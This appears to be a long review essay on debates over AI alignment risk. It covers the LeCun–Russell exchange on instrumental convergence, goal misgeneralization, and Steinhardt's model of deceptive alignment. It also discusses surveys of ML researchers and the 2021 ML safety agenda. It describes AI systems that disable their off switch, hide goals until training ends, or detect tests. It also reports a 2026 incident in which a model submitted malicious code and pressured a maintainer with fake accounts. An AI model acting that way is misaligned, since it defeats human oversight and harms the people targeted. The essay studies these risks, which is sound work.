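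Their premise may not hold for every AI system. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) cites Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, who warn that AI able to evolve could be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. If systems copy themselves with variations and the most persistent copies survive, they do undergo a kind of natural selection.

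LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and the argument that followed survives in a transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to pursue certain other goals, such as staying switched on. Russell illustrated it with a small mathematical model. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person may switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Let the coffee be worth 1 and let q be the chance that the person switches the robot off:

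Expected reward if the robot ignores the button = 1 − q

Expected reward if it presses the button = 1

The best policy is to press the button whenever q is above zero. Nobody has to program a survival instinct.

LeCun replied that designers would add a safeguard to the objective. If pressing the button loses the robot c points, it presses the button only when c is smaller than q, the chance of being switched off. When that chance is 1%, a penalty worth half a coffee is more than enough. Zador, who wanted to show that killing people would be pointless, remarked that a powerful enough robot could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off should also be avoided. The penalty works for the button but does not cover the force field, so the designer needs another term, as with the breakable things in the office that Amodei and colleagues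 imagined.

Zador's better objection was that such solutions are unnatural. He argued that attacking people is risky because they might retaliate or build other robots for protection. He compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not what anyone would expect. Russell had proved that disabling the person is optimal in one model, and Zador doubted that many real situations resemble it. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* says that "confusion hangs thick in the air" in the exchange. It argues that the participants should have asked how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system will learn to do it, neither of which they estimated.

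The objection in both exchanges combines four claims that need different answers: no sane designer would set such objectives, the scenarios yield no testable predictions, nobody can engineer safety for systems that do not exist, and ordinary testing will catch any failure.

### Bad objectives and sane designers

LeCun wrote that someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He said that cars without brakes would also kill people, but manufacturers include brakes. He added that only an incompetent designer would leave out a way to correct the objective later.

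Russell's best reply used the example of Facebook, LeCun's own employer. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had since dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said it had stopped because these were the wrong objectives. A competent company had put them into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found this unremarkable because the company had noticed the side effects and changed course.

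Russell's example refutes the claim that only fools write bad objectives, and the many agents that exploited their rewards in experiments are further evidence against it. LeCun could still argue that people will correct such mistakes, as Facebook did. By the end he accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, but he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system that was dangerous, badly designed and impossible to modify. However, the coffee robot has the same reason to resist a change to its objective as to resist being switched off, because either would stop it from getting the coffee. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, added that as agents become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and people have less time to react.

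LeCun also proposed using a second AI system to police the first. He was sure that a specialized machine would beat a general one with similar computing power. The attack on KataGo later gave this some support, since an adversary trained only for that purpose beat KataGo, a far better player, with a fraction of its computation. But that adversary could practice against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the policing system might be the one that is frozen while the other practices against it. When LeCun suggested that one AI could set another's objectives, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, Bengio replied that trained discriminators tend to be biased. Goodfellow and colleagues had noted in 2014 that a generator can exploit a fixed discriminator, and Bengio turned this drawback into an argument about safety.

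### What the scenarios predict

LeCun wrote that until someone had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous, intelligent machine, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a similar complaint when answering critics of their work who believed it would destroy the world. They said that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relied on parables and "vague theoretical arguments" instead of evidence.

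The objection is fair for one scenario, in which an AI system behaves perfectly until nobody can stop it. Nothing observable beforehand would distinguish that system from a safe one. The best reply is to test parts of the scenario in weaker systems. DeepMind had used gridworlds to test whether agents behave differently when unsupervised, and researchers could plant backdoors in models as substitutes for hidden goals.

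In October 2022 another DeepMind team studied a further step, in which a system acquires the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguished this from reward hacking, which they called specification gaming. Reward hacking results from a flaw in the designer's objective, whereas goal misgeneralization occurs when the objective is correct but the system learns a different goal that earned just as much reward in training.

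One of their agents moved through a three-dimensional world and earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order. During training it had a partner that already knew the order. The agent could therefore succeed by either of two rules:

| What the agent has learned | Partner knows the order | Partner uses a wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the spheres in the right order | Reward | Reward |
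| Follow the partner | Reward | Penalty |

No amount of testing with the knowledgeable partner can show which rule the agent learned. The team then replaced that partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it and collected penalties, even though it could observe that its reward was negative. It still moved skillfully through the world, so it had kept its abilities and used them to pursue the wrong goal.

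This also weakens the claim about sane designers, because the reward was correct. But the agent concealed nothing, and training it with a few bad partners would probably have removed the habit. Shah and colleagues classed goal misgeneralization as a kind of robustness failure, and "following" may describe what the agent did better than "having a goal". The experiment rebuts the claim that nothing here is testable, but it did not test whether a system with the wrong goal would hide that goal.

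### Work on systems that do not exist

Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, compared fear of hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has landed there. LeCun made a similar point in his remark about angels, that people could not usefully debate a machine's dangers without some idea of its design.

Russell replied to LeCun that his own argument did not need a design, because it applied to any system that optimizes a fixed, known objective. He said this covered nearly all AI at the time, and that a more capable system of this kind would be more dangerous however it worked. He proposed building machines that are uncertain what people want and so act cautiously. LeCun answered that essentially no existing system was autonomous. He wrote that existing systems optimize an objective during training and then carry out their task without regard to it, so they cannot depart from it on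 their own. As far as he could tell, nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for reaching an objective in the real world.

Russell's argument is a good reason to start research early, and some early work, such as the 2017 method for learning from human preferences, did carry over to language models. The argument is less useful for predicting what later systems would be like. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a 2023 essay by the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, argues that optimizing a network for an objective almost never makes the network want to maximize it. Language models predict text, Pope wrote, but show no desire for easily predicted text, just as water runs downhill without digging out lakebeds to get lower.

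Etzioni later suggested waiting for warning signs. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, his list included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, such as puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to. This made his position easier to test. But the signs measure what AI can do, not how long it would take to make AI safe, and language models have been able to solve the pronoun puzzles for years.

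### Testing a model that knows it is in training

Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and suggested that people would then switch the computers off. Scientific American quoted his remark along with Ng's. Steinhardt explained in *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* (2022) why people might not notice.

He imagined a model that already has a goal of its own and plans far ahead. Whenever it acts on that goal during training, the training process changes it. Suppose it values each step spent on its own goal at 1 point and counts a point that arrives one step later as worth γ (gamma) times as much. Training lasts N steps, and correcting the model takes k steps. Its choices are worth

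Hide the goal until training ends: γ^N / (1 − γ)

Act on the goal at once: (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

With N = 100 and k = 10, a patient model with γ = 0.999 gets about 905 points by hiding and 10 by acting at once. An impatient model with γ = 0.9 gets almost nothing by hiding and 6.5 by acting at once. Only the patient model has a reason to pass every test, and if it does, the testers can't learn anything about its goal from its good results. Hubinger and colleagues described this in 2019 as deceptive alignment.

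Steinhardt first thought the idea was "pretty crazy", because machine learning systems did not work that way. He came to discount this intuition, since long-term planning and awareness of the training process are useful for many tasks and could emerge without anyone designing them. He still had other doubts. An honestly aligned model would do equally well in training, so something other than training performance must determine which kind emerges. A model would probably learn what its designers wanted before it could plan far ahead. Few agents maximize any explicit reward, and detailed stories about the future are usually wrong. He concluded that this exact failure was unlikely but that something resembling it could happen.

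Steinhardt's example of a hidden threshold was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago from uranium in 57 layers. The pile did nothing at 56 layers, but with the 57th it would have killed everyone nearby within two hours if left alone. Tests on smaller piles were informative only because Fermi had a theory and took careful measurements, and Steinhardt thought AI researchers had neither. With Alexander Pan and Kush Bhatia, he had found modest thresholds of this kind in simulations with flawed rewards. As agents became more capable, some abruptly changed their behavior and did much worse at what their designers wanted.

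These arguments refute the claim that ordinary testing is sure to catch a failure, but they don't show that such a failure is likely. Steinhardt acknowledged that larger models had so far handled unfamiliar conditions better than smaller ones.

### What counts as proof

Security specialists often act before anyone has carried out an attack. In 2005 cryptographers described a shortcut for breaking SHA-1, a widely used hash function, but it still required too much computation to be practical. US officials soon told government agencies to begin moving away from SHA-1. Nobody publicly produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash until 2017. Replacing a hash function takes years, so defenders who wait for a demonstration start too late. In machine learning, by contrast, a paper that proposes a method normally has to show it working, and a wrong claim may do little harm before another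 team corrects it.

The contrast has limits. The people who ran Proofpoint wanted to know how much damage an attack could do before they rated it serious, and Gilmer and colleagues had rejected imaginary attackers with no reason to choose the attack. In security, a plausible attack usually involves a system that someone can inspect, whereas proponents of the alignment argument want the same readiness to act when both the system and the attack are hypothetical.

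Steinhardt described a similar divide, between engineering and philosophical approaches, in *More Is Different for AI* (2022), the introduction to his essays. The engineering approach starts from problems in existing systems, while the philosophical approach starts from very advanced systems and relies on thought experiments. He wrote that engineers tend to find the philosophers confused and ungrounded, and that philosophers tend to find most engineering work irrelevant to long-term safety. He had begun mostly on the engineering side, though with more sympathy for philosophy than the median machine learning researcher, whose sympathy he put at "~0%".

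In the comments on *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, a reader pointed out that all of Steinhardt's evidence for sudden changes in AI came from the engineering approach. Steinhardt answered that each approach had its own strengths. He thought machine learning usually relied on 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and he wanted a mix closer to half and half.

He gave numbers again in *Anchor Weights for ML*, where he weighted nine sources of insight about future AI. Current machine learning got about 37% of the total weight, complex systems 28% and thought experiments 19%. Evolution, humans and other animals, the basis of LeCun and Zador's article, got 8% together. These are one researcher's judgments, but they show that a person can take thought experiments seriously and still give more weight to experiments on real models.

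Pope's essay rejected security as a guide to AI safety. He argued that machine learning behaves unlike other engineering. Swapping two neighboring layers of a language model does little damage, for example, while swapping steps in a cryptographic protocol can ruin it. His main argument was that alignment, unlike security, has no adversary who adapts to defenses. "There's no creative intelligence that's plotting your demise," he wrote. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none because attackers adapt, but if an alignment technique gives a model good values 99% of the time, gradient descent will not adapt to defeat it.

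He is right that the training process is not hostile, but Yudkowsky's argument concerned optimization more than hostility. The agents in the boat race found the flaw in their reward without any hostile intent. The 99% figure also needs evidence, and if developers estimate it by testing models, they will count a model that hides its goal as a success. If each model has an independent 1% chance of bad values, the chance that at least one in 100 has them is 63%. Whether that matters depends on how much damage one such model can do. Bengio had suspected in 2019 that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and that Russell would not.

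Pope agreed that alignment is partly adversarial, since users try to trick chatbots and a badly misaligned AI would itself be an opponent. But he noted that ChatGPT did not try to trick itself, and that people can have good values even if torture or exhaustion might make them act badly. In his view, a sensible system, like a sensible person, would avoid situations that could corrupt it. He wanted researchers to avoid creating hostile systems and recognized that Yudkowsky wanted this too, but they disagreed about how hard it would be.

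### The objection after the 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) described the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

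The institute's analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), reports the kind of experiment critics had asked for. To test whether the model had attacked because it took the maintainer to be part of the exercise, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked no less often, although when questioned separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

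This incident makes it hard to maintain that worries about harmful AI behavior are untestable or concern only systems that do not exist. It is weaker evidence against the claim about sane designers, because the testers had deliberately removed safeguards. It also does not show that the model had a hidden goal or a plan to escape control, since the reported facts fit equally well with a model pursuing an assigned task by harmful means.

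Testing revealed the behavior, but the test also exposed an outsider to it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often said that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved or better at recognizing tests, and it is impossible to tell which from the attack rate alone.

Bengio's view has changed considerably since 2019, when he thought it reasonable to expect a solution to misaligned values. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he urged staff who care about safety to quit the leading developers. He also favors AI that predicts and explains the world over AI that pursues goals. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes the opposing view, apparently from LeCun, since the quotation uses his term "objective-driven AI". It calls for systems built so that they can only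 fulfill the goals people give them, within safety guardrails. This is close to what LeCun said in 2019, except that the safeguards are now part of the system's architecture. Such a design could prevent a system from ignoring a guardrail, but someone would still have to specify the guardrails correctly, and if a neural network enforced them, the system could exploit that network just as it could exploit a learned reward.

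Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between those who expect superintelligence to remake society and those who defend the status quo. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they treat AI that automates AI research as a serious possibility but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The remedy they consider neglected is resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. People can build resilience without agreeing on which scenario is right, because backups and quick repairs help after a cyberattack whether a person or a model started it.

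## What researchers said in surveys and interviews, 2016 to 2022

Etzioni's 2016 poll asked AI experts only for a date. Between 2016 and 2022, other teams asked machine learning researchers what they thought of the danger from AI, in several surveys and one long series of interviews.

### The interviews of early 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates talked to 97 researchers about the future of AI and the risks of advanced systems. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 of them at random from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and found the other five through recommendations. The conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes, as Gates notes in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. About two thirds of the researchers worked at universities, and 38 were PhD students.

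Gates asked researchers to imagine an AI system doing the job of a chief executive. Its owner tells it to maximize profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects, but engineers have trouble turning these instructions into a formula. Gates then asked what the researchers thought of the argument that "highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended" and that this is dangerous.

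Of the 95 who answered, 55 at some point called the argument valid and 58 at some point called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. The team counted anyone who ever said "valid" as accepting the argument, which gives 58%. If the team had instead counted anyone who ever said "invalid" as rejecting it, no more than 39% would have accepted it, because only 37 people never called it invalid.

Shermohammed and Gates (2023), in *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, list the common objections. Some researchers expected the normal course of AI development to solve the problem, though this category combined very different answers. Some said that humans have alignment problems too, and that this limits how much worse AI could be. Others trusted people to test systems and add safeguards before release, thought designers would not write a dangerous objective, or said alignment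 did not have to be perfect.

Gates's question combined two claims, that a system will miss its designers' intention and that this is dangerous. Someone who answers that humans are misaligned too, or that alignment need not be perfect, may accept the first claim and reject only the second. Part of the disagreement was therefore about how much harm a failure would do. The objection about testing instead assumes that people would find the failures. The inventors of image defenses had also assumed that their own tests would find failures, and they were often wrong.

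Gates also asked whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or restricting them. In Gates's example, the AI executive needs human approval for its plans, so it leaves inconvenient information out of its one-page memo. Of the 91 who answered, 55 called this argument valid at some point and 51 called it invalid; some did both. The usual objections were that designers would not write such an objective and that people or other AI systems would keep watch. LeCun had made both objections in 2019.

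Seventeen of the 97 brought up people misusing AI as a bigger worry than misaligned AI.

### Answers by field

The team sorted the researchers by the interests listed on their websites and Google Scholar pages. Someone with several interests counts in more than one row of this table.

| Research field | People (approximate) | Called the alignment argument valid at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term safety and related subjects | 17 | 82% |
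| Reinforcement learning | 20 | 70% |
| Deep learning | 26 | 65% |
| Computer vision | 20 | 43% |
| Language processing | 12 | 42% |

The near-term safety group is the best available evidence of what researchers who work on attacks thought of the alignment argument, because it included people who studied adversarial learning, security and robustness. But it also included people who worked on privacy, fairness, interpretability and even long-term AI safety, where agreement is no surprise. With only 17 people in the group, the true share could be from about 57% to 96%. The low figure for computer vision is striking because most of the famous adversarial examples are images. Vision researchers were also the least likely to have heard of AI safety.

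The team reported that one person, who had not done the interviews, assigned most of the labels without blinding, and that Gates corrected some of them but did not check them all. The team also reported that Gates skipped some questions when a researcher seemed uninterested or frustrated. The results also call for caution because Shermohammed and Gates drew lessons from the interviews about how to recruit people to alignment research. Some researchers may have sensed which answer the interviewer hoped for, and a person who came to agree after 40 minutes of discussion was counted as accepting the argument.

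### Surveys of conference authors

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences to complete a written questionnaire in May and June 2016, and 352 (21%) responded. The questionnaire included a passage by Stuart Russell. He argues that an AI system's objective may not match human values, that a capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources in order to do its task, and that optimizing an incomplete objective often pushes the variables left out of it to extreme values.

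AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, repeated the survey from June to August 2022 with authors from the 2021 conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) went to about 4,271 people, and 738 (17%) replied. Both teams asked respondents about Russell's passage: "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" They also asked how hard the problem was and how valuable it was to work on now, compared with other problems in AI.

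| Answer about Russell's problem | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| At least moderately important | 70% | 82% |
| Less valuable to work on now than other problems | 63% | 40% |
| More valuable to work on now than other problems | 8% | 27% |
| Harder than other problems | 33% | 57% |

These figures for importance are well above the 58% in Gates's interviews, but the questions differ. Russell wrote that an objective "may not be" perfectly aligned, while Gates argued that systems *will* fail. Three of the five answer options on importance also began with "yes", including "moderately important", which is an easy choice for someone without a firm opinion.

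Support for safety research in general rose too. In 2016, 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on minimizing the risks of AI, and in 2022, 69% did.

A third team, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, asked about this in September and October 2019 and reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They contacted 3,030 conference authors, of whom 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Of these, 68% wanted AI safety research to be prioritized more. But the team had changed the definition of safety research. The 2016 examples had included work on long-term existential risks, while the 2019 examples included interpretability, robustness to "distributional shifts or adversarial inputs", and making a system's behavior match its operator's intentions. Zhang and colleagues warned that the new definition might explain the increase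 since 2016. AI Impacts used the 2016 definition again in 2022 and got almost the same result as the 2019 survey, so the definition may have made little difference, although support could also have grown between the two surveys.

Researchers who work on language were more divided about advanced AI. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed them on controversial issues in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) and reported an almost exactly even split on questions about the importance of artificial general intelligence. These questions are about priorities, and someone could answer no while accepting every step of Russell's argument.

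Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how their peers would answer. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their peers believed that benchmarks were useful and that scaling could solve real-world problems. This is a reason to be careful with any insider's impression of the field, including Steinhardt's estimate of how little sympathy researchers had for philosophy.

### Calling a problem important and working on it

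In 2016, the share of respondents who called Russell's problem important and the share who thought it less valuable to work on at that time added up to 133%. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% gave both answers. They may have considered the problem important but too distant to study usefully, since the 2016 respondents on average gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years. Difficulty seems a weaker explanation, because between 2016 and 2022 more researchers came to see the problem as hard and more also came to see it as worth working on.

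Gates asked some of the interviewees whether they would work on alignment themselves. Of those who answered, 25 of the 37 who had called the alignment argument valid said no, as did almost the same proportion (9 of 13) of those who had not. But Gates tended not to ask people who rejected the arguments, so those 13 were probably more sympathetic than most who rejected them.

The people who declined gave mostly practical reasons, according to Shermohammed and Gates. They had other research priorities, skills and jobs, or felt they were not at the forefront of such research. Some wanted to see examples of the risk in current systems first. Many researchers also assumed that "other people are on top of this", meaning governments, AI companies or society in general. Nearly all of the thirteen people who were potentially interested said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research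 question or some incentive. Amodei and colleagues had tried to supply specific research questions in 2016.

Five to six months later, 82 people answered a follow-up email. Twelve of them said the interview had led them to do something new at work, but none of the twelve had expressed interest in working on alignment. The numbers are small, and the email had no question about what the new actions were.

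### Wording and response

Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers more than the passing of years does. Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do so for every *occupation*. The two questions are nearly equivalent, but the average forecast for a 50% chance was 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations.

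The questions about catastrophe also produced inconsistent answers. In 2022, AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Others were asked for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control AI, and their median was 10%, even though that is only one of the ways it could happen. AI Impacts suggested that the gap might be noise between two random groups, or that a more detailed scenario might sound more probable. Either way, the 5% median is imprecise. It also doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed. When asked about the long-run effects of advanced AI, 25% gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, while 48% gave it at least 10%.

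AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* that it now tests its questions on people who think aloud as they answer, and asks about several topics in more than one way.

The low response rates leave more room for error. The share of researchers who agreed that safety research deserves more priority would be 12% if everyone who ignored the 2022 survey disagreed and 95% if they all agreed, though neither extreme is likely. In 2016, Grace and colleagues left the subject of their survey out of the invitation to avoid attracting people with strong views. They also compared respondents with a sample of people who did not reply. The respondents had fewer citations and had spent less time in the field, 8.6 years against 11.1. Zhang and colleagues also heard disproportionately from less-cited researchers. Neither comparison can show whether people who worried about AI were more likely to reply.

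That effect can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University who had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Before it began, their average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023.

### What the answers imply about security

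Gates, Grace, Zhang and their colleagues did not ask whether making AI safe resembles computer security. Zhang and colleagues came closest when they asked researchers to rate, from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues over the next ten years. Preventing critical failures of AI systems, such as a power outage lasting several days, averaged 2.57, preventing AI cyberattacks 2.40, and making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values 2.35. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but researchers rated preventing critical failures above alignment by more than chance would explain. The cyberattack item concerned harm carried out with AI, so it is little evidence of how researchers regarded attacks on their own models.

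Russell's passage contains Yudkowsky's central point about optimization but does not mention an attacker. Most respondents thought the passage pointed to an important problem. They could think so without accepting the security mindset, and the interviewees who expected testing to catch any failure were rejecting that mindset, whether or not they thought the problem was important.

Acceptance may be high among people in near-term safety because studying attacks makes researchers more willing to believe that an optimizer will find flaws. It could equally be that people who already worry about AI choose such subjects, and the interviews can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

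### Surveys since 2022

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the next and much larger survey in the AI Impacts series. The median probability respondents gave for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as in 2022.

A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), examined why AI experts disagree. Many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least about these ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people worry, or because people who are already worried are more likely to read about them.

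Gates's interviews offer some evidence that researchers can find the alignment argument valid without prior reading. Only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment, and 30 of the 55 who called the argument valid had not. But the interviewees heard it from someone who wanted to discuss it with them, and they had an hour to think it over, which few other researchers in 2022 had been given.

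## The 2021 agenda that put robustness and alignment in one field

Some of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 wanted a specific research question before they would work on alignment. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) had already listed such questions in September 2021. It described twelve problems and put attacks on models in the same field as misaligned goals. Dan Hendrycks was then a doctoral student at Berkeley. Two of his coauthors, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, had also worked on the 2016 paper about accidents, and the third, Nicholas Carlini, had spent years breaking defenses against attacks on models.

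### The four areas

The first area, robustness, covers rare events and attackers. Faced with rare events, a car should still recognize a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden or shown on an LED panel, but ignore one on a shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. On attackers, Hendrycks and colleagues took up much of Gilmer's 2018 critique, asking researchers to look beyond small pixel changes and study visible attacks and attacks that nobody had specified in advance. Malware, for example, only has to get past the detector and need not resemble any harmless program.

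Monitoring helps people notice when something is wrong, by detecting unusual inputs and new kinds of misuse and by getting models to report their confidence accurately and answer honestly. It also includes finding hidden functionality, meaning planted backdoors and abilities that emerge unplanned, such as the arithmetic that GPT-3 learned without explicit instruction. Some behavior might resist monitoring. In one experiment, simulated organisms evolved to detect when they were being tested and to "play dead" until the test was over. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested planting hidden functions to test whether detectors find them, and running contests between attackers and auditors, like the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022.

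The alignment problems concern objectives that are hard to state, hard to optimize, easy to exploit or harmful in unexpected ways. Systemic safety, the last area, uses machine learning to protect the surroundings AI operates in. Models could detect intruders, find and patch flaws in software, or help political leaders forecast events. The agenda includes cyberdefense partly because a hacker could take control of a well-behaved AI system through the ordinary software around it.

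"Proxy gaming", which Amodei and colleagues had called reward hacking, is a problem of both robustness and alignment. An agent can exploit a learned objective much as an attacker exploits a classifier, so Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that such objectives must withstand optimizers, "which is to say they must become more adversarially robust". Amodei's team had seen the connection in 2016 and Goodfellow in 2017, but neither had built a research agenda around it.

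An appendix to the agenda lists five kinds of hazard. One of them, "Adversaries & Deception", covers any "person, system, or force that aims to attack, subvert, or deceive", so it includes both an outside attacker and a trained system that turns on its makers. The team links six of the twelve problems to this hazard, with at least one in each area. The shared label can hide differences between defenses. For example, comparing images from a car's cameras may expose a doctored sign, but it doesn't stop an agent from exploiting its reward.

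### The argument from the internet

Hendrycks and colleagues used the history of the internet to argue for starting early. Its designers built it as an academic tool, without safety or security in mind, and after decades of patches its defenses are still incomplete and increasingly complex. They also cited a report for the US Department of Defense that estimated that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. Solutions also need time because experts can miss mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 19th-century proof of the four color theorem passed peer review, and no one found the flaw for years.

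The 75% figure comes from a 1984 report on buying aircraft. Developers replace AI models much more often than air forces replace planes, so they may have more chances to correct an early mistake. The comparison with the internet works better when many products depend on one model, because a backdoor in that model can affect them all. But starting early doesn't guarantee progress, as the long struggle with adversarial examples shows.

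### What moved to the center after 2016

| Subject | 2016 accident agenda | 2021 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on models | Related topic outside the five problems | One of the two robustness problems |
| Backdoors | Not among the five problems | Part of monitoring |
| Criminal use of AI | Related topic, called "abuse" | A reason to detect anomalies |
| Ordinary software security | A few protective measures | A problem of its own, which AI should help solve |
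| Agents that exploit a reward | One of the five problems | Part of alignment, with robustness and monitoring as remedies |
| Unfamiliar conditions | One of the five problems | Extended to once-in-a-century events |
| Privacy and fairness | Related topics | Still related topics |

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues defined the field as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The earlier definition of an accident had excluded attackers, but this definition covered them without needing an exception. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar comparison and describes the 2021 scope as wider because it adds monitoring and systemic effects.

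"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" is almost as cautious in discussing superintelligence as Amodei's team had been. It mentions self-preservation and power-seeking as goals that sometimes emerge and that researchers could try to detect. It also says an advanced system might learn to deceive people without malice, because deception can win approval. It does not argue that such a system could overpower humanity, but an appendix rating the problems refers to "permanent catastrophes".

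Hendrycks said in the Alignment Newsletter that the team had deliberately avoided phrases such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) so as not to alienate readers, and had only hinted at existential risks to prevent "needless dismissiveness". He thought research aimed exclusively at AGI was a nonstarter for most academics. A researcher could therefore work on any of the twelve problems without knowing one of the main reasons for the list, so working on them is poor evidence of agreeing with that reason.

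The same appendix rates adversarial robustness as the least neglected of the twelve problems and among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, although the team considered robustness to unforeseen attacks fairly neglected. Adversarial robustness also ranks below proxy gaming and hidden functionality in importance. The team thought progress on those two would reduce the "more plausible" permanent catastrophes.

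### Two attempts at persuasion in 2022

The next year, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, a Yale undergraduate, wrote a series of online posts called Pragmatic AI Safety. In the fifth, they went back over most of the 2021 problems and explained how each related to existential risk. They wrote that much of the original paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of the subject.

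The posts were also meant to change how people already worried about AI worked. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that mathematical work on hypothetical systems had made little progress and could not absorb many newcomers. Machine learning researchers break a distant goal into small problems, measure their progress and have to convince anonymous reviewers. Hendrycks and Woodside offered these methods as a complement to existing approaches. But the inventors of image defenses had also measured their progress, and for years they drew the wrong conclusions from the results.

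For researchers who wanted a method, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrowed terms from engineering. They broke down the risk from a given danger as

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

where the multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. The owner of a chemical plant can use safer chemicals (less hazard), build far from houses (less exposure) or give the workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). In AI, alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring the exposure and robustness the vulnerability. Attacks and misaligned goals thus become parts of one calculation.

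Hendrycks and Mazeika also measured reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. By this measure, the leading robust classifier in Bunzel's comparison has 1.2 nines on ordinary images and 0.6 under attack. If catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate, each added nine makes the expected wait for one ten times longer. Hendrycks and Mazeika called this assumption simplistic. It is least realistic with an adversary, who can find one failure and repeat it.

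The 2021 agenda recommended making attacks more expensive instead of looking for a perfect defense, and suggested that this could help against both people and "hypothetical strong AI optimizers". Yudkowsky's fictional security expert, Coral, had set a more demanding standard, that designers should remove the assumptions that need defending. Higher costs may well deter a spammer, but they are less likely to deter a system in training, because its developer pays for the search.

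Hendrycks and Mazeika took care not to sound alarmist. They labeled power-seeking, deception and other dangers "speculative" and noted that some estimates put existential risk over the next century at a single-digit percentage. They also provided a form, the X-Risk Sheet, to help authors analyze how their papers affect existential risk.

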